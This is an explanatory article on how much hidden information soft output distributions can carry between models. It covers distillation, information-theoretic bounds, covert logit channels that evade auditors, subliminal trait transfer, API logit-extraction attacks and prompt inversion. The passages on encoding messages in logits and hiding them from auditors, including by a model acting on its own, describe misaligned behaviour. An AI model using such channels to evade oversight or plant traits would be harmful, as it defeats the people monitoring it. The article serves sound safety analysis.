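# How much hidden information can soft output distributions carry between models?

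## What are soft outputs, and in what sense can they hide information?

A neural network that classifies images or predicts the next piece of a text gives every possible answer a probability. The full list of probabilities is called a soft output, or a soft label when it serves as a training target. Most users see only the most probable answer, but engineers who want to copy the network's abilities into another network often keep the whole list, because a network usually learns more from it than from the top answer alone. This procedure is called distillation. The network that supplies the probabilities is the teacher, and the network that learns from them is the student.

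A soft output can carry more information than anyone meant to pass on. Two teacher models may agree on every top answer and still differ systematically in how they divide the small remaining probability among the other answers. A student model that learns to reproduce these probabilities may pick up whatever caused the difference, which could be a fact the teacher memorised or a preference it acquired. We can therefore treat the soft output as a communication channel and ask how many bits it carries.

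### From logits to soft labels

The last layer of the network produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible output. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten logits. A language model has one for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary, and it produces a fresh set at every position in the text. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

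T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a classifier with three classes looks at a photograph and produces the logits 5, 2 and 1.

| Class | Logit | Soft label, T = 1 | Soft label, T = 5 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 0.936 | 0.500 | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.047 | 0.275 | 0 |
| Truck | 1 | 0.017 | 0.225 | 0 |

The hard label keeps only one output. For a language model, that output may be the most likely token or one sampled from the model's probabilities. Raising the temperature T flattens the soft label but doesn't change the order of the probabilities. If the probabilities are exact, it also loses no information, because the difference between two logits equals T times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

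To train the student, engineers run it on the same input, compute its own probabilities q at the same temperature, and adjust its parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

This loss equals the entropy of the teacher's distribution p, which the student cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution q departs from p. It is zero only when the two match, so minimising the loss means matching every probability in p.

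The extra information in a soft label enters training through the gradient of the loss with respect to each student logit, (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T, where qᵢ is the student's probability for class i, pᵢ is the label's, and T is the temperature. Suppose the student starts with a probability of one third on each of "cat", "dog" and "truck", and the image shows a cat. A hard label pushes "dog" and "truck" down equally, with a gradient of 0.333 each. A soft label at temperature 1 pushes "truck" down slightly harder than "dog", with gradients of 0.316 and 0.287. At temperature 5, the gradients are 0.542 and 0.293 after multiplying by T² to offset the shrinking of gradients at high temperatures. The gap between the two gradients, which reflects the higher probability the teacher gives to "dog" than to "truck", is more than eight times as large as at temperature 1.

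### "Dark knowledge"

That correction by T² comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which gave distillation its name and its usual form. Rich Caruana and collaborators had earlier trained small models to match a large model's logits directly, and Hinton and colleagues showed that distillation reduces to this at very high temperatures. They argued that soft labels are useful because they include the probabilities of wrong answers. A good classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the chance it gives to a carrot. These ratios reflect how the model generalises, and hard labels omit them.

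Their experiments used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained on hard labels without regularisation, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, its errors fell to 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 images of 3s in the test set, mainly because one parameter, its bias for the answer "3", was too low. After they raised that bias, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to pictures of other digits.

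Later writers call this content "dark knowledge". In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) still describe it as unclear what the dark knowledge in soft labels is and how to quantify it reliably.

### Where soft labels are in use

Developers now distil language models on a very large scale. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), every model in the open-weight family, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, learned from a teacher during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model reads trillions of tokens. At each position, the student received probabilities for only 256 of the 262,000 vocabulary entries, sampled according to the teacher's distribution, with the rest set to zero. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes the next generation's pre-training as similar. Complete sets take too many resources to store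 and move, which is also why *Let the Data Decide* (2026) keeps only the teacher's k largest logits.

On-policy distillation has spread quickly in the later phase of training that shapes a model's behaviour. In ordinary distillation, the student learns from texts it did not write, so it gets no guidance on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. In on-policy distillation, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes it, the student answers a prompt and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token of the answer. Training then rewards the tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student did and penalises the others. On average, this lowers the reverse KL divergence, D(q‖p), where q is the student's distribution and p is the teacher's. The company used this method to raise an 8-billion-parameter student's score on a set of competition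 mathematics problems from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It estimated that this took nine to thirty times less computation than further training on the teacher's texts.

In that version, the teacher returns one number per position, its log-probability for the token the student wrote. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a final model that learned from more than ten specialist teachers through on-policy distillation, which entirely replaced an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that the one-number estimate was noisy and tended to make training unstable, so it used the teachers' full distributions over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. The full logits would not fit even on disk, so the system stores each teacher's last hidden state, the much shorter vector from which the final layer computes the logits, and rebuilds them when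 the student needs them. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats DeepSeek's openness about this choice as unusual, but public training tools now offer losses over the top k tokens or the full vocabulary as a setting.

Outsiders get far less of the distribution. Some commercial interfaces return log-probabilities along with the text. OpenAI's *Create a model response* includes them as an option, and *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, from the company's Java library documentation, refers to the 20 most likely tokens. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* gives a maximum of 20 for Gemini models on its cloud platform. Access seems to be narrowing. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error that GPT-5-series models typically return, which says that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities,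 although GPT-5.1 did give some. A Google user complains in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that the company's newer interface omits the setting. Soft outputs can therefore carry the most hidden information between a developer's own models, or from models whose weights anyone can download.

### Measuring what a channel carries

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, supplies the units. The entropy of a random quantity X is

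H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and gives the average number of bits needed to record its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The three-class soft label above has an entropy of 0.40 bits at temperature 1 and 1.50 bits at temperature 5, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three classes.

Those last entropy figures measure the uncertainty of a single draw from the distribution. The list of probabilities can carry much more information because its entries are real numbers. Raising the temperature nearly quadruples the entropy here but adds no information to the list, since anyone can convert one version into the other. When Hinton and colleagues wrote that high-entropy soft targets provide much more information per training case, they were referring to what a student can use.

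Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who has seen Y. Suppose that somebody tosses a fair coin and, on tails, swaps the two lower logits in the example, so that the teacher produces 5, 1, 2 instead of 5, 2, 1. The most likely class is "cat" either way and reveals nothing about the coin. The soft label reveals the full bit, because a glance at "dog" and "truck" settles the matter. One label drawn at random from the distribution reveals about a hundredth of a bit: it is nearly always "cat", and a draw of "dog" or "truck" is only a hint. The KL divergence between the two versions is correspondingly small, 0.04 bits, so an observer who sees only sampled labels would need a good many before being confident of telling the versions apart.

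The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information that any choice of inputs can achieve:

C = max I(X;Y), over all distributions of the input X

Shannon proved that suitable codes can send messages at any rate below C with as few errors as one likes, and that no code can do so above it. The definition of C assumes the best possible encoder and decoder, and a student in training is neither.

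In computer security, a covert channel is a path that carries information although its designers never meant it for communication. Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent, whereas encryption hides what a message means but not that it exists. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect hidden messages. The steganography literature calls the person doing this the warden, but "auditor" is a more natural word for someone examining model outputs.

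### Contained, extracted, unnoticed

How much information a soft label can hide depends on who receives it, so the question has at least three answers.

One way to measure the information hidden in soft outputs is by how much a reader who knows where to look could recover. Anyone who controls the teacher's logits could write a message in their fourth decimal place. Adding 0.0001 to the logit for "dog" changes its probability at temperature 1 by about four parts in a million, and a program that has the code can read that change. The amount of information depends on the number of probabilities, their precision and how freely the sender can choose them.

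A student cannot extract more information through ordinary training than the outputs contain, and it may extract far less. The change of four parts in a million shifts the student's gradient by the same tiny amount, which is lost in the random variation of training unless the same shift recurs consistently over many examples. Hinton and colleagues noted that one handwritten 2 may have a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another has the reverse. This difference is meaningful and plainly visible in the numbers, but at temperature 1 it hardly affects the loss. Large vocabularies make the problem worse. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) starts from the observation that the teacher's logits carry rich knowledge about all the tokens, but after the softmax most minor tokens give the student nearly identical gradients.

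How much a student learns also depends on its own state. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, trained the same students with different teachers and found that some larger teachers with higher test scores passed on little, while teachers of the student's own size produced substantial gains. They split the squared size of the student's average update into three factors: how much the teacher and student disagree, how strongly the student's parameters respond to that disagreement, and how far the updates from different positions reinforce one another instead of cancelling. A large disagreement can therefore produce a very small update. The form of the training signal also limits learning. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that when the teacher scores only the tokens the student wrote,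 an alternative that the teacher prefers but the student almost never produces gets little direct correction.

Another amount is the covert capacity, which is the number of bits a sender can convey while keeping the chance of detection below a set limit. It depends on whether the auditor sees only sampled text or the full probabilities, whether the auditor has a reference model (a copy of the teacher without the trait in question), and how many false alarms the auditor will tolerate. Covert capacity has no fixed relation to the amount of information students extract. An auditor may catch a pattern in the decimals that no student would have learned, and may miss a slight bias, spread over millions of tokens, that a student learns completely.

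### Accidental and deliberate signals

Much of the information that soft labels carry is not put there deliberately. Behrens and Zdeborová showed this in a very simple case. They scattered points on a plane, gave each point one of three labels at random, and trained a teacher until it had memorised them all. They then trained students on 60% of the points. Students given the teacher's soft labels got about 50% of the remaining points right, while those given hard labels got about 30%, no better than guessing. Since the labels were random, there was no pattern to infer, so the soft labels for some points carried information about what the teacher had memorised about others.

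Traits can also pass between models without anyone intending it, even through plain text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. The version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, limits the effect to students whose base model is the same as the teacher's or behaves like it.

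A deliberate signal has a sender who chooses it, who might be a person with control over the teacher or, in principle, a capable model acting on its own. The sender can pick the code an auditor is least likely to check and share a secret key with the receiver. Capacity and covert capacity are the right measures for deliberate signals because both assume an encoder that makes the best use of the channel. For an accidental signal, they give only upper bounds, and the informative measure is the measured transfer, which is how much more of the trait the student shows than a matched student whose teacher lacked it. In a mixed case, somebody deliberately shapes a teacher's outputs so that ordinary training will plant a trait in any student that learns from them. This sender can't choose the decoder and has to work with whatever gradient descent picks up.

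An auditor looking for an accidental signal doesn't face a deliberate sender trying to avoid detection, but also has no codebook to seize or guess. Cloud and colleagues searched their data for signs of the teacher's trait, both with language models and by reading many examples themselves, and neither method detected the trait reliably.

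## How many bits fit in one output distribution?

This section calculates upper limits on how many bits a soft label can hold at a single position in the text, assuming the sender and receiver agree on the best possible code. The example is Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. It chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256 and computes the logits from a last hidden state with 4,096 entries (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*).

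### Counting every number

A number stored in b bits can take 2ᵇ values, so a list of V such numbers can take 2 to the power bV values and holds at most bV bits. With 16-bit logits, the example gives 128,256 × 16 = 2,052,096 bits, or about a quarter of a megabyte per token.

Counting probabilities instead of logits gives a different figure, because probabilities must sum to 1 and people usually round them to a fixed number of decimals. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Distillation as Data Compression*, needed such a count because they were compressing training sets into a few synthetic images, and the soft labels threatened to take up more space than the images. For K classes and a precision of ε, their estimate is

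bits ≈ −(K − 1) log₂ ε − log₂ (K − 1)!

We can check the formula on the cat, dog and truck classifier from the previous section. Three probabilities given to three decimals can form 501,501 different lists that sum to 1, which is 18.9 bits, as the formula predicts. A hard label for three classes holds at most 1.6 bits. With a large vocabulary, though, fixed decimals turn most of the probabilities into zeros, because a value like one in a billion is too small to record. Logits in floating-point format can still distinguish such a token from one that is a thousand times less likely, so 2.05 million bits is the right starting point for a student that trains on stored logits.

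Sixteen bits per number is a realistic width. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues inferred the number format inside commercial models from a single response. Converting logits to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same constant, so they searched for a constant that would turn the 20 returned values back into numbers that a given format can represent. They found 32-bit logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and a 16-bit format in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The interfaces usually return 32-bit numbers in both cases, according to *precision extraction*, a blog post on the same work. For a 16-bit model, twenty 32-bit values therefore occupy 640 bits but hold at most 352 bits of information, 16 for each logit and 32 for the shared constant.

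### The hidden state sets a lower ceiling

The logits cannot vary freely, because the model computes all of them from the much shorter hidden state. If h is the hidden state, with d entries, and W is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token and d columns, then the logits are

z = W h

The logit vector z has V entries, but it is always a weighted sum of the d columns of W, so it lies in a space of at most d dimensions.

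For example, suppose the three-class classifier had a hidden state with a single entry, and W contained 5, 2 and 1. Its logits would always be multiples of (5, 2, 1). The classifier could become more or less confident that a picture shows a cat, but it could never produce (5, 1, 2), so its output could not reveal the coin toss that swapped "dog" and "truck" in the previous section. Producing both (5, 2, 1) and (5, 1, 2) would require a hidden state with at least two entries.

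The same limit applies to probabilities. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) prove this in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of those logarithms. This removes the constant that softmax introduced and leaves a linear function of h, whose values again span at most d dimensions.

To turn dimensions into bits, suppose that the receiver knows W. The model then computes z from h by a fixed rule, and two different sets of logits must come from two different hidden states. There cannot be more possible outputs than possible hidden states, so

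H(z) ≤ H(h) ≤ 16d = 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 bits

That is 8 kilobytes, about 1/31 of the naive count. The size is the same whether the interface returns 32-bit or 64-bit logits, because extra digits computed from the same h add no information. DeepSeek's engineers used this redundancy when they stored their teachers' hidden states instead of the full logits.

A receiver who doesn't know W could also learn about W from the outputs. In the example, W contains 525 million numbers, or 8.4 billion bits, and a teacher whose fine-tuning changed this matrix may reveal part of its trait there. But because W is the same at every position, once the receiver has collected 4,096 linearly independent outputs, every later output is a weighted sum of those, and each new position adds roughly the information in its hidden state.

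Nearly all current models also normalise the hidden state to a fixed length before the final layer. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) show that this places the logits on the surface of an ellipsoid inside the d-dimensional space. For Llama 3 8B, the constraint removes about one of 4,096 degrees of freedom, so it hardly affects the bit count. It does make the output hard to forge, because an outsider needs about 4,096 outputs to find the space but 8,394,752 to determine the ellipsoid.

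### When the ceiling fails

The bound of 65,536 bits depends on nothing reaching the logits except through h. A person who runs the model can break that condition with one line of code that adds a message m after the final layer:

z′ = W h + m

The message can be any list of 128,256 numbers, so the ceiling returns to the naive 2.05 million bits. The fourth-decimal code in the previous section was of this kind. A receiver who knows W can easily read the message. Apart from rounding errors, unmodified logits vary in only 4,096 of the 128,256 dimensions, so the receiver discards those and reads whatever the sender put in the other 124,160. An auditor can do the same calculation, so a sender who fears detection has to keep the message inside the original 4,096-dimensional space, where the lower ceiling applies.

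In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) propose a subtler alteration that companies could use to conceal a model's size. They added columns to the final matrix of GPT-2 Small, at right angles to the existing ones, and filled the matching entries of the hidden state with random noise. The added columns were small enough to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged, but the model appeared from outside to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. Replacing the noise with a message would provide room for 256 extra numbers per position, or 4,096 bits at 16 bits each.

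Changing the logits by a fixed rule adds no information, because h still determines the result. This is true even if the change moves the logits out of the d-dimensional space, as rounding does slightly and a nonlinear function could do by a large amount. Carlini and colleagues also suggest splitting the final layer in two with a nonlinear step in between. That would defeat their method of measuring d but would not change the ceiling in bits.

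### Measuring the hidden size of commercial models

Early in 2024, both groups used this low-rank structure to measure the undisclosed dimensions of models. In the basic method, researchers send a model many different prompts, collect the full vector of logits for each, and arrange the vectors as the columns of a matrix. Each of the first d columns normally adds a new direction, but every later column is a combination of earlier ones, so the rank of the matrix (its number of independent directions) stops growing at d. Rounding errors can make later columns appear independent, so researchers look for a sudden drop in the singular values, which measure how much of the matrix each direction accounts for.

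Carlini and colleagues found the drop at 2,047 on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with 2,048 hidden entries. On GPT-2 Small, they found it at 757 instead of 768 because the model used only 757 directions at its default precision. The remaining directions appeared at higher precision but were very weak. The nominal d can therefore overstate how many directions a model's outputs use.

Commercial interfaces did not return full logits, only the log-probabilities of about five top tokens. They did let customers add a bias to the logit of any chosen token, and that was enough. Let R be the token that normally comes first. Adding a large bias B to the logits of four other tokens lifts them into the top five, and the response then shows all five log-probabilities y. For each lifted token i,

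zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this with four new tokens at a time recovers the whole vector. It takes about 25,000 requests for a vocabulary of 100,000.

Carlini and colleagues found hidden sizes of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, at a cost of one or two dollars each. They also measured the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right, and asked them not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also recovered the whole final matrix of ada and babbage, up to a linear transformation, for under $20 in total.

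Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the singular values drop between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true embedding size was 4,096, since designers favour powers of two and any corrupted output adds a false dimension. At 16 bits per entry, that would put the ceiling for each position at 65,536 bits, the same as in the worked example. After collecting enough outputs to span the space, they needed only 4,096 values of a new distribution to calculate the other 96,000 or so, which cut the number of requests from about 20,000 to 800.

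OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini's group warned them. At OpenAI, logit bias still affects which token the model picks, but it no longer changes the returned log-probabilities. Users noticed at once, and posts in two threads on the company's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now* and *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, date the change to 3 or 4 March 2024. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface still accepts biases from −100 to 100 on supported models.

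After the change, obtaining a full distribution took more requests but was still possible. If the interface returns only the chosen token, an outsider can raise the bias on another token step by step until that one wins, and the bias at the crossing point gives the difference between the two logits. *Language Model Inversion* (2023), which mainly aimed to reconstruct hidden prompts from output probabilities, puts the number of requests at the vocabulary size times the bits of precision. This equals the naive count, with one bit per request. Carlini and colleagues needed fewer requests because they adjusted many tokens at once, recovering 18 bits of precision with 3.7 requests per logit. No method can get more than log₂ V bits from one request, about 17 in the example, because the answer is always one of V tokens.

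### From the full list to one token

Most receivers see only part of the output distribution. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens at each position.

A top-k list holds information in two places: in which tokens appear, and in their values. There are "V choose k" possible sets of k tokens, so with b bits per value the ceiling is

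bits = log₂ (V choose k) + k b

The formula counts unordered sets of tokens because the values already give the order. For V = 128,256 and k = 20, the first term is 20 × 16.97 − log₂ 20! = 339.4 − 61.1 = 278 bits. The twenty values add 320 bits, for a total of 598 bits.

| What the receiver gets at one position | Calculation | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| All logits, each counted separately | 128,256 × 16 | 2,052,096 |
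| All logits, computed from h with W known | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| 256 tokens with values | 2,660 + 4,096 | about 6,760 |
| Top 20 tokens with values | 278 + 320 | about 600 |
| Top 5 tokens with values | 78 + 80 | about 158 |
| Identity of the top token | log₂ 128,256 | 17 |
| One sampled token | entropy of the distribution | typically a few |

The 256-token row matches the number of entries that Gemma 3 students received, though Gemma's vocabulary is about twice as large. The top-k formula reaches 65,536 bits when k is about 2,900. Beyond that, the hidden state is the tighter limit, so longer lists don't raise the maximum.

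The last row has to be counted differently. A sampled token could be any of the 128,256, which would give about 17 bits of entropy if all were equally likely. In ordinary text, a few candidates have most of the probability, so the entropy is much lower. Most of that entropy is random noise from the draw, as in the coin example.

The rows with values also overestimate the capacity. Real logits stay within a limited range, so many of the 65,536 patterns of a 16-bit number never occur. Chauvin and colleagues found that the values also vary between identical requests, partly because other customers' requests share the same batch. This noise reduces how much a receiver can reliably read.

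### Whole sequences are also compressible

The hidden-state bound applies to one token at a time, but the distributions at different positions are far from independent. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a much larger table. Each row stands for a "history", such as a prompt, and each column stands for a possible continuation plus one candidate for the next token. Each entry is the logit the model gives that candidate after reading the history and the continuation. A row therefore records how the model would behave along every continuation in the table, given one history.

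Low-rank tables approximated the real ones well, with up to 10,000 histories and as many continuations. The i-th singular value fell roughly as i to the power −α, with α slightly above one half in most of the trained models. This structure was missing in a model before training (α was about 0.37) and emerged early in pre-training. The size of the hidden state doesn't explain the structure, because it limits the rank only of the columns for a single next position.

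*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which the full table would have a rank of exactly d. One could then choose d basis histories and write the row of any other prompt as a weighted sum of their rows. Golowich and colleagues tried this on a real model. They expressed a Wikipedia prompt as a weighted sum of nonsense prompts made of shuffled tokens, then generated a continuation by querying the model only on the nonsense prompts. The result was closer to the model's real distribution than several baselines were, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

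This result does not set a new ceiling in bits. When α is above one half, a fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy however large the table grows, but that rank may be large. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, α was 0.536. If this power law continued indefinitely, capturing nine tenths of the table's total squared size would take a rank of about 40 trillion. A low-rank approximation looks much better when measured by KL divergence, which gives little weight to unlikely tokens. A faint trait could be carried by the part that the approximation drops.

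### Why more positions do not mean proportionally more bits

At 65,536 bits per position, a million positions of training text could hold 66 billion bits. The teacher's weights set one limit on this total. Anyone who had the weights and the text could compute every distribution and would learn nothing more from seeing them, so the distributions can't add more information to the text than the weights contain. For 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, that is 128 billion bits. If every position carried its full 65,536 bits, just under 2 million positions would reach this limit, and pre-training uses trillions of tokens.

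For a hidden trait, the limit is far lower. Let T be the trait, Y everything the teacher outputs across all positions, and S the trained student. If the student has no other source of information about the trait, then T influences S only through Y. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that no processing of Y can increase what it reveals about T:

I(T;S) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ H(T)

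The second step holds because the trait's entropy measures the total uncertainty about the trait. The student cannot learn more bits about the trait than that, however long the text is.

Later positions contribute less because they partly repeat what earlier ones revealed. Suppose the coin is tossed once, and on tails the classifier swaps its two lower logits for all 100 cat photographs. The student sees one sampled label per photograph. The first label reveals 0.0102 bits about the coin, and all 100 together reveal about 0.6 bits. Multiplying the first label's contribution by 100 would give 1.02 bits, which is more than the one bit a coin toss contains. More labels bring the total closer to 1 bit but never above it. With full soft labels, the first photograph reveals the whole bit and the other 99 add nothing.

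Repetition still helps a student in training, but it leaves the amount of information in the outputs unchanged.

The traits in question take few bits to specify. If a teacher's favourite animal is equally likely to be any of 1,000, naming it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Whether a model flatters its users takes one bit if the answer can only be yes or no, though that bit may matter a great deal. A system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation, takes more. At 17 bits per token, a 40-token prompt takes 680 bits, or perhaps 200 if a good compressor uses the predictability of English to reduce this to 5 bits per token.

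The length of a system prompt also gives a rough estimate of the size of more complicated traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an automated search for the system prompt that best accounts for a set of training data, in this case pairs of preferred and rejected answers selected to make student models sycophantic or misaligned. For almost all the students, at least one of three searches found a prompt that exposed the trait, while unselected data almost always led to generic prompts. This suggests that a few hundred bits can describe such a trait, but the test favoured that result because the selection method itself used a system prompt to define the trait.

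Even short outputs can hold more information than these sizes require. The top 20 tokens at a single position, with their values, could encode sixty preferences from a list of 1,000, or a short system prompt. With an agreed code, the identity of one top token would be enough to specify one preference.

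## What has been recovered from real output distributions?

Researchers have also tested how much information they can recover from outputs when nobody is trying to send a message. They have recovered the prompts that language models were answering and random facts that a teacher model had memorised.

### Prompts from a single distribution

A language model's probabilities for the next token depend on all the text before it, including text that the user cannot see. *Language Model Inversion* describes the first attempt to recover a prompt from one such distribution. The researchers ran 2.33 million prompts through Llama-2 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and recorded its probabilities for the next token after each prompt. They then trained a second model, the inverter, to write out the prompt from those probabilities. The inverter was T5-base, a text-to-text model with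 222 million parameters that takes a sequence of word vectors as input. To fit that format, the researchers took the logarithms of the 32,000 probabilities, cut the list into 42 pieces and converted each piece into a vector that T5 could process like a word.

The inverter recovered 26.6% of new prompts exactly. Its average BLEU score, which measures overlap in word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59. On the chat version of Llama-2, it recovered 23.4% exactly. Another inverter, trained on text sampled from the chat model, recovered no prompts exactly and had a BLEU score of 26. Wrong reconstructions from the probabilities were generally on topic. For example, a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* was reconstructed as the same kind of question about Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. The inverter that used probabilities did worse on prompts unlike those in its training data,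 and recovered 10.5% exactly on a set of programming tasks.

Limited capacity in the output distribution cannot explain the failures. The prompts had at most 64 tokens, and specifying 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 958 bits. Llama-2 7B's hidden state has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits per entry the low-rank bound allows 65,536 bits.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the whole prompt to be present in the output distribution. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different inputs to a transformer language model lead to different hidden states. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two inputs with the same hidden state. Their algorithm reconstructs the exact text from hidden states, though it needs the state at every position of the input. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026),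 in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, worked from the last layer of GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. The rate rose to 97.5% when the search considered more candidate tokens, so most of the errors had been near misses. The 26.6% therefore measures how well one inverter worked, and the distribution probably contained far more information.

### How much of the distribution a decoder needs

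Much of the information about a prompt is in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. *Language Model Inversion* took 100 passages from Wikipedia, replaced one word in each with a synonym, and compared the model's output distributions before and after. It measured the KL divergence and counted how many bits differed when the probabilities were stored at 16-bit precision. The further back the changed word was, the closer the KL divergence came to zero, but many bits still differed, because changes among unlikely tokens barely affect KL divergence.

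They then altered the distributions before passing them to the inverter. Recovery was best at temperature 1 and got worse at higher or lower temperatures. They also tried top-k truncation and top-p truncation, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. In both cases, the inverter needed almost the whole distribution to perform well. Finally, they kept only the k largest, k smallest or k random probabilities and replaced the rest with an average value. The largest were the most useful, and the smallest were only slightly better than a random selection, but no selection worked well until it included nearly all the probabilities.

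The inverter was trained on complete distributions at temperature 1, and the paper mentions no retraining for the altered ones, so these sweeps do not measure what a truncated list contains. Changing the temperature is reversible if the numbers are exact, so the decline at other temperatures must come from the inverter or from rounding.

SODA, a different decoder introduced in *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025), needs far less of the distribution. It assumes that the reader has the model's weights and can search for the input directly. SODA starts with an even blend of all tokens at each input position. It runs the blend through the model, compares the result with the observed output, and uses the gradient to adjust the blend until it settles on particular tokens. Skapars and colleagues tested it on random inputs of one to three tokens to TinyStories-33M, a very small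 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The table gives the percentage of inputs that SODA recovered exactly within 1,000 steps.

| Logits seen per output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, text only | 0.7 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Top 1 | 1.6 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
| Top 5 | 19.5 | 66.7 | 87.5 |
| Top 25 | 54.7 | 94.9 | 91.6 |
| Top 100 | 91.8 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
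| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

With one output token, the top 100 logits were nearly as good as the full list, although they make up only 0.2% of it. Even where SODA failed, the information was often there. Three random tokens take 47 bits to name, and a top-5 list with 16-bit values can hold about 150, but SODA succeeded in only 19.5% of cases. The bottom row shows this more clearly, because the logits of 100 positions include those of the first and so can't contain less information. Recovery still fell from 99.9% to 94.1% because the search became harder.

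Skapars and colleagues also counted how often SODA found a wrong input that reproduced the observed output. With the text of a single output token, 98.2% of its apparent successes were wrong. Adding the top logit reduced this to 78.6%, and adding the top two or more reduced it to zero. These results fit a rough estimate that assumes each value has about 16 usable bits. A top-1 list then holds at most 32 bits, too few to distinguish all three-token inputs, while a top-2 list holds up to 62.

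Longer inputs are much harder to recover. With the full logits of one output token and up to 100,000 steps, SODA recovered 100% of three-token inputs on TinyStories-33M but only 13.6% of ten-token inputs. On Qwen-2.5-3B, a larger model, it recovered no inputs of nine or ten tokens. Across all lengths up to ten tokens on TinyStories-33M, SODA recovered 79.5% of inputs, while a trained inverter of the earlier kind recovered 3.9%. The inputs were random tokens, so the inverter could not use what it had learned about how people write prompts.

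### More positions, and text alone

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the low-rank structure of model outputs to work with the distributions from many positions of an answer at once (*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*). About 4,200 log-probabilities from a Llama-2 distribution are enough to reconstruct the model's hidden state up to a linear transformation, so they gave T5 one short vector per position instead of 42 pieces of a single distribution.

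With one position, the inverter recovered 24.3% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat, about the same as before. With 64 positions, it recovered 51.1%. It recovered 60% of programming prompts, which were not in its training data, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. On the newer Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered 33% with 32 positions.

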